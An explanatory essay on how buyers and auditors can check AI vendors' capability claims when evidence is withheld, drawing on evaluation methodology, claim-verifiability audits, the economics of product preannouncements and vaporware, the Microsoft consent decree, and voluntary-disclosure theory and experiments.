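# Verifying AI capability claims when vendors withhold the evidence

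## What vendors claim and what they hold back

AI developers, and the firms that build products on their models, regularly publish capability claims. A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a given kind of task at a given level, under conditions that the vendor may or may not state. Buyers use these claims to choose products, legislators to decide what needs regulating, and forecasters to estimate how fast the field is moving. Often none of them can check a claim because the vendor has withheld the system, the test or some of the results, and sometimes the product is still months away.

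A hypothetical customer service vendor claims, "Our agent resolves 80% of support tickets on its own." What would a reader need to know to check this claim?

### Reading the claim word by word

"Our agent" covers at least two things, a model and a scaffold. The model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its instructions, repeated attempts, and tools such as a browser or a command line. Together they form an agent, a system that uses those tools to carry out a task over many steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that testing an agent means testing the model and scaffold working together. The vendor in the example may have built only the scaffold and rented the model from someone else.

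Vendors can mean different things by "resolves." *Autonomous Resolution*, from Intercom, which sells the support agent Fin, distinguishes two meanings. A "hard" resolution usually requires the customer to confirm that the problem is solved, while a "soft" one requires only that the customer leave without asking for more help. A customer who gives up can therefore count as a soft resolution. Vendors can also grade either what the agent says it did or what happened. Anthropic, for example, distinguishes an agent's message that it has booked a flight from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. So two vendors could grade the same agent on the same tickets and publish quite different numbers.

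Suppose the vendor's 80% success rate comes from a test of 100 tickets. Another 100 tickets of the same kind would probably give a slightly different rate. A 95% confidence interval accounts for this variation with a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the test. For a success rate *p* over *n* tickets, the usual approximation is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here gives 72% to 88%. With 1,000 tickets, the range narrows to about 77.5% to 82.5%. The interval accounts only for random variation, so if the vendor picked easy tickets, testing more of them does not correct the bias.

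An agent can also succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next, so evaluators run several trials of each task and report either pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, or pass^*k*, the chance that all of them do. If the agent has an 80% chance on every ticket and the trials are independent, three trials give a pass@3 of 99% (1 − 0.2³) and a pass^3 of 51% (0.8³). But real tickets vary in difficulty. If the agent always solves four tickets in five and never solves the fifth, both figures are 80% for any number of trials. A buyer would want to know which case applies, because in the second the firm can route the tickets the agent can't solve to its staff.

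A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems on the same test. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's abilities, risks and tests. It is usually the fullest public account of how the developer got its numbers.

### Six things a vendor can withhold

Even when the wording of the claim about support tickets is settled, the vendor can withhold the model, the failed or unreported attempts, the test tasks, the scaffold and compute, the human help, and the version tested. Disclosing any one of these changes what the claim means.

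A reader who has no access to the model, or to the agent running on it, has only the vendor's word. Most people were in this position with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described but did not release to the public. A buyer who has access can test the vendor's claim by running the agent on last month's tickets.

Leaving out failed attempts can inflate a vendor's published success rate. Suppose the vendor ran every ticket three times and counted it as resolved if any run worked. If all tickets are equally hard, a published 80% then corresponds to a first-try rate of about 42%. The full claim would be "our agent resolves about 42% of tickets on the first try, and 80% if someone picks out the good run." A vendor can also inflate the rate by running the whole test several times and publishing only the best round.

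The meaning of a percentage depends on which tasks were tested. Fin's own advice to buyers, *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, points out that resolving 85% of password resets is a different problem from resolving 65% of all incoming queries, including refunds and troubleshooting. It tells buyers to ask which queries are in the denominator. Once the vendor shows the tickets, the claim might narrow to "our agent resolves 80% of password resets."

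Readers easily overlook scaffold and compute because they picture one product with one level of skill. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical command-line tasks, Anthropic found a gap of 6 percentage points between its most and least generously resourced set-ups, which differed only in infrastructure. For the support agent, the full claim might be "80%, with ten minutes of computing per ticket and a custom link to the order database," and a buyer who will have neither should expect a lower figure.

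Human help affects whether a vendor can say its AI works "on its own." Intercom now charges for Fin by the "outcome," which it counts when Fin completes an action the customer configured it to perform. The customer's workflow may include a human agent where necessary. This is a sensible way to price a product, but a count of outcomes can include conversations in which a person did part of the work. If the vendor disclosed such help, the invented claim might read "80%, with staff approving every refund."

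Finally, the vendor does not name the version it tested. Developers save many checkpoints of a model, and two checkpoints under one name can differ in ability. Vendors also change the tools and instructions around the model after launch. Naming the version could reveal that the 80% score was measured in March, on a model customers no longer get. According to Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, showing that a deployed agent is the one its vendor documented requires records from actual runs. These must identify the model, the tool definitions and each control, such as an approval step, and all of them must match the documented ones. Current guidance covers less. Zhao notes that a draft on documentation from NIST, the US standards agency, addresses data sets and models but leaves whole systems to future work.

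### False claims and selected ones

A vendor can do all of this without lying. The 80% figure could be true in every version of the ticket claim above. Selective disclosure means publishing some true results and withholding others that would change how a reader judges the published ones. By contrast, if the agent resolved 60 tickets out of 100 and the vendor announced 80%, the claim would be false, and the test records would prove it.

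Anthropic, whose Claude models Fin uses, published a case study under the headline *Intercom provides customer service tech that delivers up to 86% resolution rates*. The same page gives Fin's average resolution rate "out of the box" as 51%. Both figures can be true because "up to" marks the top of a range, and Anthropic published both. But a reader who saw only the headline and took 86% as typical would overestimate that average by 35 percentage points.

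A vendor can also be selective in its wording, by running a narrow test and describing the result in broad terms. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, gives the example of GPQA, a respected science benchmark that companies often cite as evidence of general reasoning ability. The guide recommends asking what the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. For the support agent, a score on password resets does not match a claim about "support tickets," however carefully the vendor measured it. *Audit Cards* (2025) notes that even a technically rigorous evaluation can mislead if the developer reports it selectively.

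Checking the published figure is enough to catch a false claim. A selectively reported claim passes that check, so the reader needs the withheld material to see what is wrong with it. Zhao's verdict of "undecidable" is useful here. An auditor can give it instead of "supported" or "contradicted," and should then name the missing record. The ticket claim as first stated is undecidable for six separate reasons.

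### Why vendors withhold

Vendors sometimes withhold full results because they know the results are weak, but there are other reasons. Some of the best evidence on those reasons comes from public procurement. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks AI vendors to fill in a FactSheet with 23 open questions. For *Disclosure or Marketing*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed sheets and interviewed 19 vendors and officials. Of the 39 sheets, 21 gave no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure of performance without giving a number. One vendor that did give a number wrote "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but did not describe the test. The same vendors said much more about what their products were for.

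In the interviews, vendors talked mostly about competitors. One feared that public-records law would put whatever it wrote "right into your competitor's hands." Another said of its methods, "that's our edge." Protecting trade secrets is a plausible motive, but a vendor with weak results would have every reason to offer the same explanation. Some vendors could not have answered fully even if they had wanted to, because they had built on another company's model and that company had not told them what was in it.

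Developers also withhold evidence for safety reasons. Publishing the exact tasks and prompts from a test of cyberattack skills could give attackers instructions. Developers may also keep test questions private because a model trained on them may score higher than it would on unseen ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce that risk. Privacy can therefore make a score more trustworthy, even though it prevents readers from inspecting the test.

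When evidence is missing because of cost, the vendor often has no result to hide. More test items and trials take money and staff time, so a small firm may never have run the test a buyer wants to see. There is also no settled list of what a vendor should report. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that closed in March 2026, described consistent practices for valid and transparent evaluations as "only beginning to emerge."

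### How much of what vendors publish can be checked

Developers publish little evidence about agents in particular. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by the end of 2025. Only 9 agents came with results on capability benchmarks, and for 23 the researchers found no information on third-party testing. Only four had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Most of the others run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model. The model's developer may well have published a system card, but that card doesn't cover the scaffold the customer is paying for.

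Counting documents does not show whether a reader could verify what is in them. For the 2026 audit *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury collected 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, and assessed whether a reader could validate each claim using only the information released with it. Chaudhury scored every claim on a six-field reproducibility rubric devised for the audit; these fields are separate from the six withheld items above. Only 21% of the claims, about 13 of the 61, were directly verifiable.

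The claims that failed did so mainly because their wording was ambiguous, they didn't fully describe the test protocol, or they didn't give access to the context of the evaluation. The ticket example has all three problems. The word "resolves" is ambiguous, the description of the test leaves out details such as the number of attempts or the scaffold, and the tickets themselves are unavailable.

The published material could not settle the other 79% of claims, but that does not make them false. An outsider who can use the model may be able to check them by running a fresh test. The 21% figure is also uncertain. Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept. It has a single author and uses its own rubric, and a second reader might well draw the line between clear and ambiguous wording elsewhere. The sample is only 61 claims, so even if they were drawn at random from everything that developers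 publish, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 13% to 33%.

*From Claims to Compliance*, a larger audit by Mahule, rated 412 claims from 68 model cards, the short documentation pages that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and from 24 reports by HELM, a benchmarking project. On a three-point scale, 38.1% of the claims were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Among safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% were unsubstantiated. The 38% rated "well supported" here can't be meaningfully compared with the 21% rated "directly verifiable" in the smaller sample, because the standards and the documents differ. In both samples, though, the published evidence fully supported fewer than half of the claims.

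## Why firms announce products early

Many capability claims concern products that nobody outside the firm can use yet. A preannouncement is an announcement of a product well before customers can buy or test it. If the product arrives long after its promised date, or never, people in the computer industry call it vaporware. Economists have studied preannouncements and vaporware since the 1980s, mostly in software and hardware markets.

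Late products are easy to find. In October 1990, *PC Week* reported that Microsoft's operating system DOS 5.0 could be out as early as the first quarter of 1991, and it came out in June 1991. *Vaporware* (Levy, 1996) gives this example but counts only intentionally false announcements as vaporware. The dates alone do not show whether Microsoft expected the delay.

### Announcements that make buyers wait

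Even an honest announcement can decide which of two products wins a market. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied goods with network effects, which become more useful as more people use compatible ones. A word processor is an example if colleagues need to open each other's files. The people who already use a product are its installed base.

Suppose a word processor is worth 10 to an office, plus 1 for every 100 offices that use it. 200 offices already use it, and another 100 offices choose a word processor each month. In six months, a second firm will have ready an incompatible program worth 13, plus 1 for every 100 offices that use that program.

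If the second firm keeps quiet, the next six months' buyers take the old program, which then has 800 users and is worth 18 to a newcomer. The first office to consider the new program would get only about 13 from it, so it picks the old one, and so does the next office. But suppose the second firm announces its program today and all 600 buyers wait. The old program still has 200 users and is worth 12, while the 600 offices can adopt the new one together and get 19 each, minus what they lose by waiting. In this case, a truthful announcement changes which program wins.

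The original 200 offices lose because their program is worth 12 instead of the 18 it would have reached. Farrell and Saloner call such users "stranded." A market can also keep an old standard too long, because the first people to switch suffer most from incompatibility. An early announcement encourages switching, so it helps when users are too slow to switch and does harm when they already switch too readily. Farrell and Saloner therefore found its effect on welfare ambiguous.

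There is some evidence that announcements slow a rival's sales. The announcement of DIVX, a competing format, slowed the adoption of DVD, although DVD won in the end (Dranove and Gandal, 2003, cited in Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005, *Strategic Product Pre-announcements in Markets with Network Effects*).

### A promised date and a penalty for missing it

Farrell and Saloner assumed that firms announce truthfully. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001), in *Truth or Consequences*, let a dominant firm lie about its release date. The firm, which alone knows its development costs, announces a date to a potential rival, which then decides whether to develop a competing product. If the dominant firm ships late, it incurs a penalty that grows with the delay. A parameter, β, scales the penalty and represents the harm lateness does to the firm, such as lost customers or a damaged reputation.

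To see what β does, suppose that keeping the rival out is worth $10 million to the dominant firm, and that the rival stays out if it expects the product in about a year. The penalty is β for each month of delay. The dominant firm could have low costs and need 12 months, fairly low costs and need 15, or high costs and need 24. These figures are invented, but they reproduce the model's three cases.

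| β, per month late | Cost to the 15-month firm of promising 12 | Cost to the 24-month firm of promising 12 | What a promise of 12 months tells the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | $1.5 million | $6 million | Nothing, since any firm would make it |
| $2 million | $6 million | $24 million | The product will take 12 or 15 months |
| $5 million | $15 million | $60 million | The product will take 12 months |

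With the low penalty, even the slowest firm gains by promising a product in 12 months, so the rival has no reason to believe anyone. With the high penalty, lying costs more than the $10 million it could earn, so announcements are true. With the middle penalty, vaporware is profitable for the 15-month firm, which has to exaggerate by only three months, but not for the slow firm, which would have to exaggerate by a year. The rival then cannot tell the 15-month firm from the fast one.

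Choi and colleagues object that Bayus and colleagues assume the penalty without explaining where it comes from. There is evidence, though, that delays cost firms money. Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan (2004), in *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?*, cite a study by Hendricks and Singhal of 101 firms that missed their introduction deadlines. News of the delay cut the firms' market value by 5.25% on average. Presumably only part of that fall was a penalty for breaking a promise, because investors would also have allowed for lost sales.

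Bayus and colleagues also collected data on 123 software products from 1985 to 1995. Wu and colleagues report that 47% of the products were more than three months late, and that delays of three months or more were less common at larger firms. They take this as a sign that dominant firms are careful about dates, because these firms have a reputation to protect and a long delay can attract regulators. In the model's terms, such firms face a higher β. But a large firm may also have more engineers to put on a product that is behind schedule, so we can't conclude from this pattern that the smaller firms were bluffing.

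### Whether late firms meant to be late

Some firms may deliberately promise dates that are too early, but a record of late products doesn't prove intent, because engineers who underestimate the work can also cause missed dates. Wu and colleagues cite a 1995 survey of 8,000 US software projects in which 84% ran late, went over budget or lacked some planned features.

Wu and colleagues came closer to separating intent from ability by asking managers about both. They surveyed marketing executives in computer hardware, software and telecommunications, and analyzed 113 preannouncements. About 70% of the products were late, by 9.3 weeks on average. Delays were longer when the firm announced to pre-empt or answer a competitor, which suggests that intent played a part. Ability seems to have mattered too, since delays were also longer for more innovative products and shorter where departments coordinated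 well. Coordination had the strongest statistical support of any factor in the study.

The link with competitive motives does not prove deceit. As the authors point out, a firm rushing to answer a rival may announce a product it has barely designed, and then fail to finish it on time despite intending to. The answers also came from the firms' own managers, and only 16.4% of those approached replied.

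In the survey, firms whose new product threatened sales of their old one were later than others. Wu and colleagues had expected these firms to hurry, because customers who are waiting for a new product don't buy the old one. Osborne Computer, a standard warning, announced its next machine too soon, lost the sales of its current ones and filed for bankruptcy. Wu and colleagues suggest that managers put off replacing a product that was selling well. If so, a firm can choose to be late without having planned to when it announced the date.

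Buyers can use these findings without knowing what a firm intended. A date deserves less trust if the firm announced it for a very novel product in response to a competitor.

### Spending a reputation or protecting it

Levy models when a firm profits from giving buyers a false release date. Two firms sell similar products with network effects, and one of them will release an upgrade at date 3, 4 or 5, but buyers don't know which date. Buyers will pay extra to join that firm's network just before they expect the upgrade, so if it will be ready at date 4 or 5, the firm would like them to expect it at date 3. Whether the firm announces date 3 depends on what buyers believed beforehand. In the table, *x* is the probability they gave to date 3 and *y* the probability they gave to date 4.

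| Buyers' beliefs | Firm ready at date 4 first announces | Firm ready at date 5 first announces |
|---|---|---|
| *x* above 1/2, *y* above 1/3 | 3 (false) | 3 (false) |
| *x* above 1/2, *y* below 1/3 | 4 | 3 (false) |
| *x* below 1/2, *y* above 1/3 | 4 | 4 (false) |
| *x* below 1/2, *y* below 1/3 | 4 | 5 |

In Levy's model, a firm announces false dates when buyers are trusting and true ones when they are skeptical, because it gains nothing from a lie that nobody believes. Levy describes successful vaporware as a firm "cashing in on its reputation." That result depends on the firm having only one upgrade to sell, after which its reputation is worth nothing to it. The model also leaves out honest mistakes, so Levy advised against any change in the law.

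Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010), in a later paper also called *Vaporware*, modeled a firm that announces one product and then another, which gives it a reason to protect its reputation. Their 2005 version, which includes network effects, shows the trade-off most fully. Each product turns out strong or weak, and more capable firms produce strong ones more often. The firm learns which it has before buyers do and can then call the product strong at no direct cost, which economists call "cheap talk."

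Suppose the firm earns the following profits, which satisfy the model's assumptions:

| | Buyers wait for the product | Buyers don't wait |
|---|---|---|
| Strong product | 6 | 1 |
| Weak product | 2 | 0 |

Suppose a firm's first product is weak, and the firm counts profit from its second product at half its value because it comes later. If the firm bluffs about the first product, buyers wait for it and the firm earns 2, but they then discover the lie and won't wait for the second. If it tells the truth, it earns nothing now, but buyers will wait for the second product. A firm with an 80% chance of a strong second product expects a total of 2.4 from bluffing and 2.6 from honesty, so it tells the truth. If that chance is 40%, the totals are 2.2 and 1.8, so it bluffs.

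A firm bluffs if its chance of a strong product is below a cut-off of 2*L*(1 − δ) / [δ(*H* + Δ − 2*L*)], and tells the truth if it is above. *L* and *H* are the improvements that a weak and a strong product offer over the existing one, Δ is the network benefit, and δ is the weight the firm gives to the future. In the example, *L* = 1, *H* = 3, Δ = 2 and δ = 0.5, so the cut-off is two-thirds. If δ rises to 0.8, the cut-off falls to one-sixth and both firms tell the truth.

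A buyer can learn something from an announcement even if it might be a bluff. Suppose there are 100 firms with δ = 0.5, half with the 80% chance of a strong product and half with the 40% chance. Of the 50 more able firms, the 40 with strong products announce them and the other 10 admit that theirs are weak. All 50 less able firms announce a strong product, but only 20 have one. So 60 of the 90 announcements are true, and an announcement raises a buyer's estimate of the chance that a product is strong from 60% to 67%. This small increase can be enough to make waiting worthwhile.

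Choi and colleagues prove that buyers are better off on average when firms are allowed to make such announcements, even though some firms lie. Their proof requires both that buyers understand which firms have a reason to bluff and that they discover the product's true quality when it arrives.

### What rivals and investors learn

A firm may also tell the truth when lying carries no penalty. Ofek and Turut (2013), in *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, modeled an established firm and a possible entrant, both unsure whether a new product would sell. Announcing the product may scare off the entrant, but it also suggests that the established firm expects strong demand. A firm with reliable forecasts announces truthfully if announcing early would win it many customers. If it would win few, the firm does best to develop the product quietly ("suddenware"). Bluffing suits a firm with unreliable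 forecasts and few customers to win by announcing.

Investors seem to distinguish between costly and costless promises. In emlyon business school's *Companies, when to fanfare in product announcements?*, Mishra and Dalman (2023) summarize their study of 149 product launches that firms had preannounced within the previous year. They classed 78 of the preannouncements as costly, like Netflix's statement that it had agreed to pay $1 billion for streaming rights, and 71 as costless, like Coca-Cola's statement that it would add new flavors. Share prices rose around the launch only if the preannouncement had been costless. Mishra and Dalman's explanation is that investors had already believed the costly promises, so they learned nothing new from the launch.

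The study gives little guidance on vaporware, because all 149 products were launched. It includes no firms that made a costless announcement and never delivered, so it can't show what happens to a firm that breaks such a promise. The costless announcements probably also differed from the others in more than cost, since the researchers identified them by looking for phrases such as "minor changes".

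### The Microsoft consent decree

The US Department of Justice accused IBM of breaking the law by announcing its System/360 computers prematurely to hurt competitors. In a 1983 book about the case, quoted by Choi and colleagues, Fisher and colleagues replied that announcing "truthful information about products cannot be anticompetitive." They thought firms were unlikely to lie deliberately, because a firm that did would lose its good reputation.

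In July 1994, the government charged Microsoft with using unlawful license terms to protect its monopoly in personal-computer operating systems. The same day, they filed a consent decree, a settlement that a judge must find to be in the public interest. On February 14, 1995, Judge Stanley Sporkin refused to approve it. His *Memorandum Opinion* gives four reasons: the government had told him too little about its investigation, the decree was too narrow, it did not address other anticompetitive practices, and its enforcement provisions were weak.

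Vaporware was one of the practices the decree did not address. Sporkin defined it as announcing a product before it is ready solely to stop consumers from buying a competitor's product that is on sale or about to be. He reasoned that customers were already reluctant to leave an operating system with so many users and programs, so Microsoft could keep its market share by responding to a better product with an announcement. Microsoft denied the accusations.

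Sporkin had also received *Memorandum of Amici Curiae in Opposition to Proposed Final Judgment* (Reback, Creighton and colleagues, 1995), a brief from lawyers for anonymous competitors of Microsoft. Garth Saloner, co-author of the 1986 model, had helped the lawyers prepare its economic arguments.

The U.S. Department of Justice had taken the opposing view two weeks earlier, in a memorandum answering the judge's questions about vaporware. It argued that a preannouncement breaks antitrust law only if it is knowingly false and helps the firm gain or keep market power. It said that honest statements about future products help buyers decide what to buy, and that wanting to take a competitor's sales is not enough for liability, since every vigorous competitor wants that. The department knew of no case in which a court had found that a false preannouncement had the necessary effect on the market.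 It had not charged Microsoft with vaporware, and it argued that the judge therefore could not reject the settlement on that ground.

Farrell and Saloner's result supports Sporkin on one point, that a true announcement can tip a market toward the firm that makes it. But they found that this could be good or bad for users overall, which gives little support for a general ban. Choi and colleagues object that punishing only false announcements would be difficult in practice, because a court would struggle to establish whether a firm had delivered the quality it promised, especially for features that did not exist when it promised them.

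The appeals court sided with the government in 1995. Judge Silberman, writing for the court, held that Sporkin had exceeded his authority and ordered the decree approved. Because the complaint contained no vaporware charge, the case never tested whether Microsoft's announcements had been false.

### Which assumptions fit AI developers

AI vendors have the same motive to make buyers wait. A company about to sign a year's contract for a customer service agent may hold off if a better-known vendor announces one that resolves 80% of tickets. Once the company has built its procedures around an agent, it will be slow to switch. The network effects in Farrell and Saloner's and Levy's models are probably weaker in AI, though. A customer who rents a model month by month can try a competitor's without giving up much, and gains little from other firms using the same one.

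Models based on release dates fit AI claims less well, because most of these claims concern ability. Delays are easy to observe, which is how Bayus and colleagues could check 123 products for them. But to check a claim that an agent resolves 80% of tickets, someone has to run the agent on comparable tickets, with the same scaffold and number of attempts. If the vendor withholds what they would need to do this, it faces almost no penalty for exaggerating. This is the low-β case, in which an announcement alone should not persuade anyone.

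Choi and colleagues' model is closer to AI developers' situation because its announcements concern quality. Its weakness here is that it assumes buyers learn the true quality on delivery. Buyers may learn the quality of an agent they can use, but they may never receive a withheld model. Even after a release, customers may be using a different checkpoint from the one the developer described, so a disappointing result does not show that the original claim was false.

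If buyers can eventually test the claims, frequent releases should encourage honesty, because a developer caught exaggerating about one model may struggle to sell the next. A start-up that must raise money this quarter has less reason to care about future sales. In the worked example, lowering the weight on the future from 0.8 to 0.5 was enough to make the less able firm switch from honesty to bluffing.

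The effect of announcements on rival developers is less clear. A claim of a large lead might discourage a small firm from entering the market. Every competitor might equally learn from it that the problem can be solved, which is close to the reason Ofek and Turut give for firms to keep quiet.

Intent is as hard to prove for AI capability claims as for software announcements. A developer that tested its agent on easy tickets may sincerely believe its 80% figure, just as a software team may sincerely believe its schedule. Comparing the claim with the agent's later performance would show that the claim was wrong, but not whether the developer meant to mislead. To establish that, an investigator would need the developer's records of every test it ran before the announcement, including the ones it did not report.

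## What buyers can infer from silence

In several of the models above, firms tell the truth because lying would hurt them later. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) instead assume that a seller can't lie but can withhold information. Both conclude that the seller would disclose everything relevant, because buyers would treat any omission as bad news. Grossman showed that this holds even for a monopolist whose customers will never deal with it again. Economists call the result unraveling.

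Suppose 1,000 vendors have each tested a support agent on the same tickets, and their scores (the share of tickets resolved) are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If nobody published a score, buyers would value every agent at the average, 0.5. Every vendor above 0.5 would then gain by publishing. Only vendors below 0.5 would stay silent, so buyers would value their agents at 0.25. Vendors between 0.25 and 0.5 would then publish too, and buyers would value the remaining agents at 0.125. This continues until only the vendor with the worst score has no reason to publish.

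Buyers can interpret vague claims the same way they interpret silence. Grossman imagines a box that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says it contains "at least six," buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven could have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, an agent advertised as resolving "over 70%" of tickets probably resolves barely more than that, while a claim of "up to 86%" sets no minimum.

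Milgrom's proof shows why a seller can't gain by being vague. A seller can always publish everything and have buyers estimate its quality correctly, so it will be vague only if buyers would then estimate its quality to be at least as high as it really is. But buyers who reason correctly are right on average, so if none of their estimates is too low, none can be too high.

The argument depends on four assumptions: buyers know that the seller has a result, publishing it has no downside for the seller, buyers can check what the seller publishes, and buyers reason correctly about what the seller withholds. Each can fail in AI markets.

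### Sellers who may have no result

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information when disclosing it would not hurt their firms' earnings. Smith's Stanford lecture, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives one explanation. A silent manager may have nothing to disclose and no way to prove it, so managers with bad news can stay silent and pass for managers with no news.

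Let *p* be the probability that a vendor has a result, and let *t* be the score at which a vendor gains equally from publishing and from silence. Two kinds of vendor stay silent. A share 1 − *p* has no result, and their agents average 0.5. A share *pt* is hiding a score below *t*, and their agents average *t*/2. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they value a silent vendor at the average of the whole group:

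[(1 − *p*) × 1/2 + *pt* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

At the cut-off, this value equals *t*. Rearranging gives:

*pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0

| Chance that a vendor has a result (*p*) | Cut-off (*t*) | Silent vendors out of 1,000 | Silent vendors hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 707 | 207 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 316 | 216 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 100 | 90 |

If half of vendors have a test result, a vendor that scored 0.3 does better by withholding it, because buyers will value a silent vendor at 0.41. If nine in ten have a result, the same vendor does better by publishing. Buyers should therefore be more suspicious of silence when the vendor is likely to have run the test. A large developer has probably run the standard benchmarks, so its silence about one of them is a bad sign. A start-up may not have had the money to run them, so its silence is weaker evidence of a poor score.

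Suppose someone publishes a list of the vendors that ran the test, without their scores. For a vendor on the list, *p* is 1, so unraveling resumes and all but the worst publish. In the table's first row, the silent group shrinks from 707 vendors to the about 500 that have no result. Buyers will value these vendors at 0.5 instead of 0.41, so the list also helps vendors that never ran the test.

### Sellers for whom publishing is costly

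Vendors may also stay silent because disclosure can cost them money (Verrecchia, 1983). If it costs *c*, a vendor publishes only if its score exceeds the score buyers would otherwise assume by at least *c*. Buyers assume the average score of silent vendors, which is half the cut-off *T* if scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. So *T* − *c* = *T*/2, and *T* = 2*c*. Vendors below 0.2 stay silent if the cost is 0.1, and vendors below 0.8 stay silent if it is 0.4. If it is 0.5 or more, nobody publishes.

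Publishing costs can keep good results hidden. In Verrecchia's model, a vendor whose agent resolves 79% of tickets may stay silent if publishing is expensive enough, and a buyer who assumed the worst would overlook that agent. In Dye's model, a vendor that hides a result has a below-average one, because the cut-off for publishing is always below the average score.

Disclosure can cost a vendor money apart from the expense of testing. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows. The vendors who told the GovAI Coalition's researchers that they feared competitors were claiming this kind of cost. Whether the claim is believable depends on what the vendor is withholding. According to Smith, a firm has reason to withhold good news that would also encourage its competitors, such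 as evidence of strong demand. News that only this firm has improved tends to discourage competitors, so the firm gains by publishing it. A support vendor's method may be worth protecting, but it is harder to see how a competitor could use the mere fact that the agent resolves 80% of tickets.

### Sellers whose statements nobody can check

Grossman contrasts apples, which are easy to count, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which a patient can't verify, partly because it isn't clear what "best" means. If vendors can make claims like the doctor's, one that scored 0.3 can announce 0.8 "in internal testing" instead of staying silent. Buyers then learn little from either an announcement or its absence. Chaudhury's audit found many AI claims that buyers can't verify.

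Grossman's remedy is a warranty. A car buyer can't easily judge a car's build quality but can tell when the car breaks down. If the manufacturer could offer full cover against breakdowns but offers less, buyers should infer that it expects to profit from the difference. Grossman also gives the example of a lawyer who charges $1,000 for losing a case and $10,000 for winning it.

Charging for each resolved ticket works similarly, since a vendor with a weak agent earns less. But both sides must be able to observe the event that triggers payment. If a ticket counts as resolved when the customer gives up, the vendor gets paid for some of its failures, and its willingness to accept the contract is weaker evidence of quality.

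### Whether people read silence as bad news

Even where the other three assumptions hold, buyers may not be suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game in which a sender holds private information and decides whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were too trusting about what they had not seen, at least without repeated feedback. On average, senders predicted the receivers' behavior accurately, and those who expected more trust withheld more.

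In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) ran a game closer to a vendor's situation, because its evidence was true but noisy. The 414 participants were students at Columbia and New York University. In each round, a sender learned whether an urn was red or yellow, which were equally likely, and saw some balls drawn from it at random. The balls were graded from A to D. In a red urn, 45% were A and 10% were D, while in a yellow urn, 10% were A and 45% were D. The sender could show some of the drawn balls to a receiver, who then estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when the estimate was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate.

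When senders could show every ball they held, they showed 66% of the balls if they held one and 63% if they held three. Theory predicted at least 78% and 73%. Receivers were too optimistic about the balls they didn't see, even though after every round they learned the urn's color and all the balls the sender had held. Farina and colleagues analyzed only the last 15 of the 30 rounds, so the receivers had had time to learn. Professional buyers with more at stake might do better than students, but they seldom get such feedback, because a vendor that hides a score rarely reveals it later.

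Partial disclosure can also leave buyers less suspicious than they should be. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes an experiment in which senders revealed more bad news when they could disclose two attributes than when they could disclose only one, because they expected receivers to be suspicious if they disclosed one and hid the other. Receivers did not become more suspicious. A buyer could make the same mistake when a vendor publishes its AI agent's speed and price but not its resolution rate.

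Evidence from real markets is mixed. Farina and colleagues cite Jin and Leslie's (2003) study of restaurant hygiene grade cards, which found that restaurants, like the players in the laboratory, concealed more than unraveling predicts. But company managers often publish bad earnings forecasts. Smith cites Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020), who found that models of voluntary disclosure can't explain how often this happens. Those models assume that managers care only about today's share price, but a manager may also want a reputation for candor or fear a lawsuit for keeping quiet. An AI vendor that depends on repeat customers could have similar reasons to publish a poor result.

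### When the seller picks the evidence

Vendors seldom stay completely silent and more often disclose selectively. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only *k* pieces of evidence from a seller who has *N*. The seller shows the best *k*, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one shown.

Other groups in Farina and colleagues' experiment played this game, with senders who had 10 or 50 balls and could show only one or three. These senders filled at least 95% of their places, mostly with their best balls. Receivers allowed for this selection, but not enough. When they saw a single A, they put the chance of a red urn at 82% if it was the sender's only ball, and at 64% if the sender had chosen it from 50. If every sender had shown their best ball, the right answer in the second case would have been about 50%, because almost any 50 balls from either urn include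 an A.

Some senders were more honest than that. In two of the groups, 9% and 17% avoided showing good balls from a yellow urn, although this cost them money, so receivers had some reason to trust them. But receivers adjusted too little even given how senders actually behaved. For single balls of the same grade, they lowered their estimates by 17 percentage points when the sender had 50 to choose from, but should have lowered them by 26.

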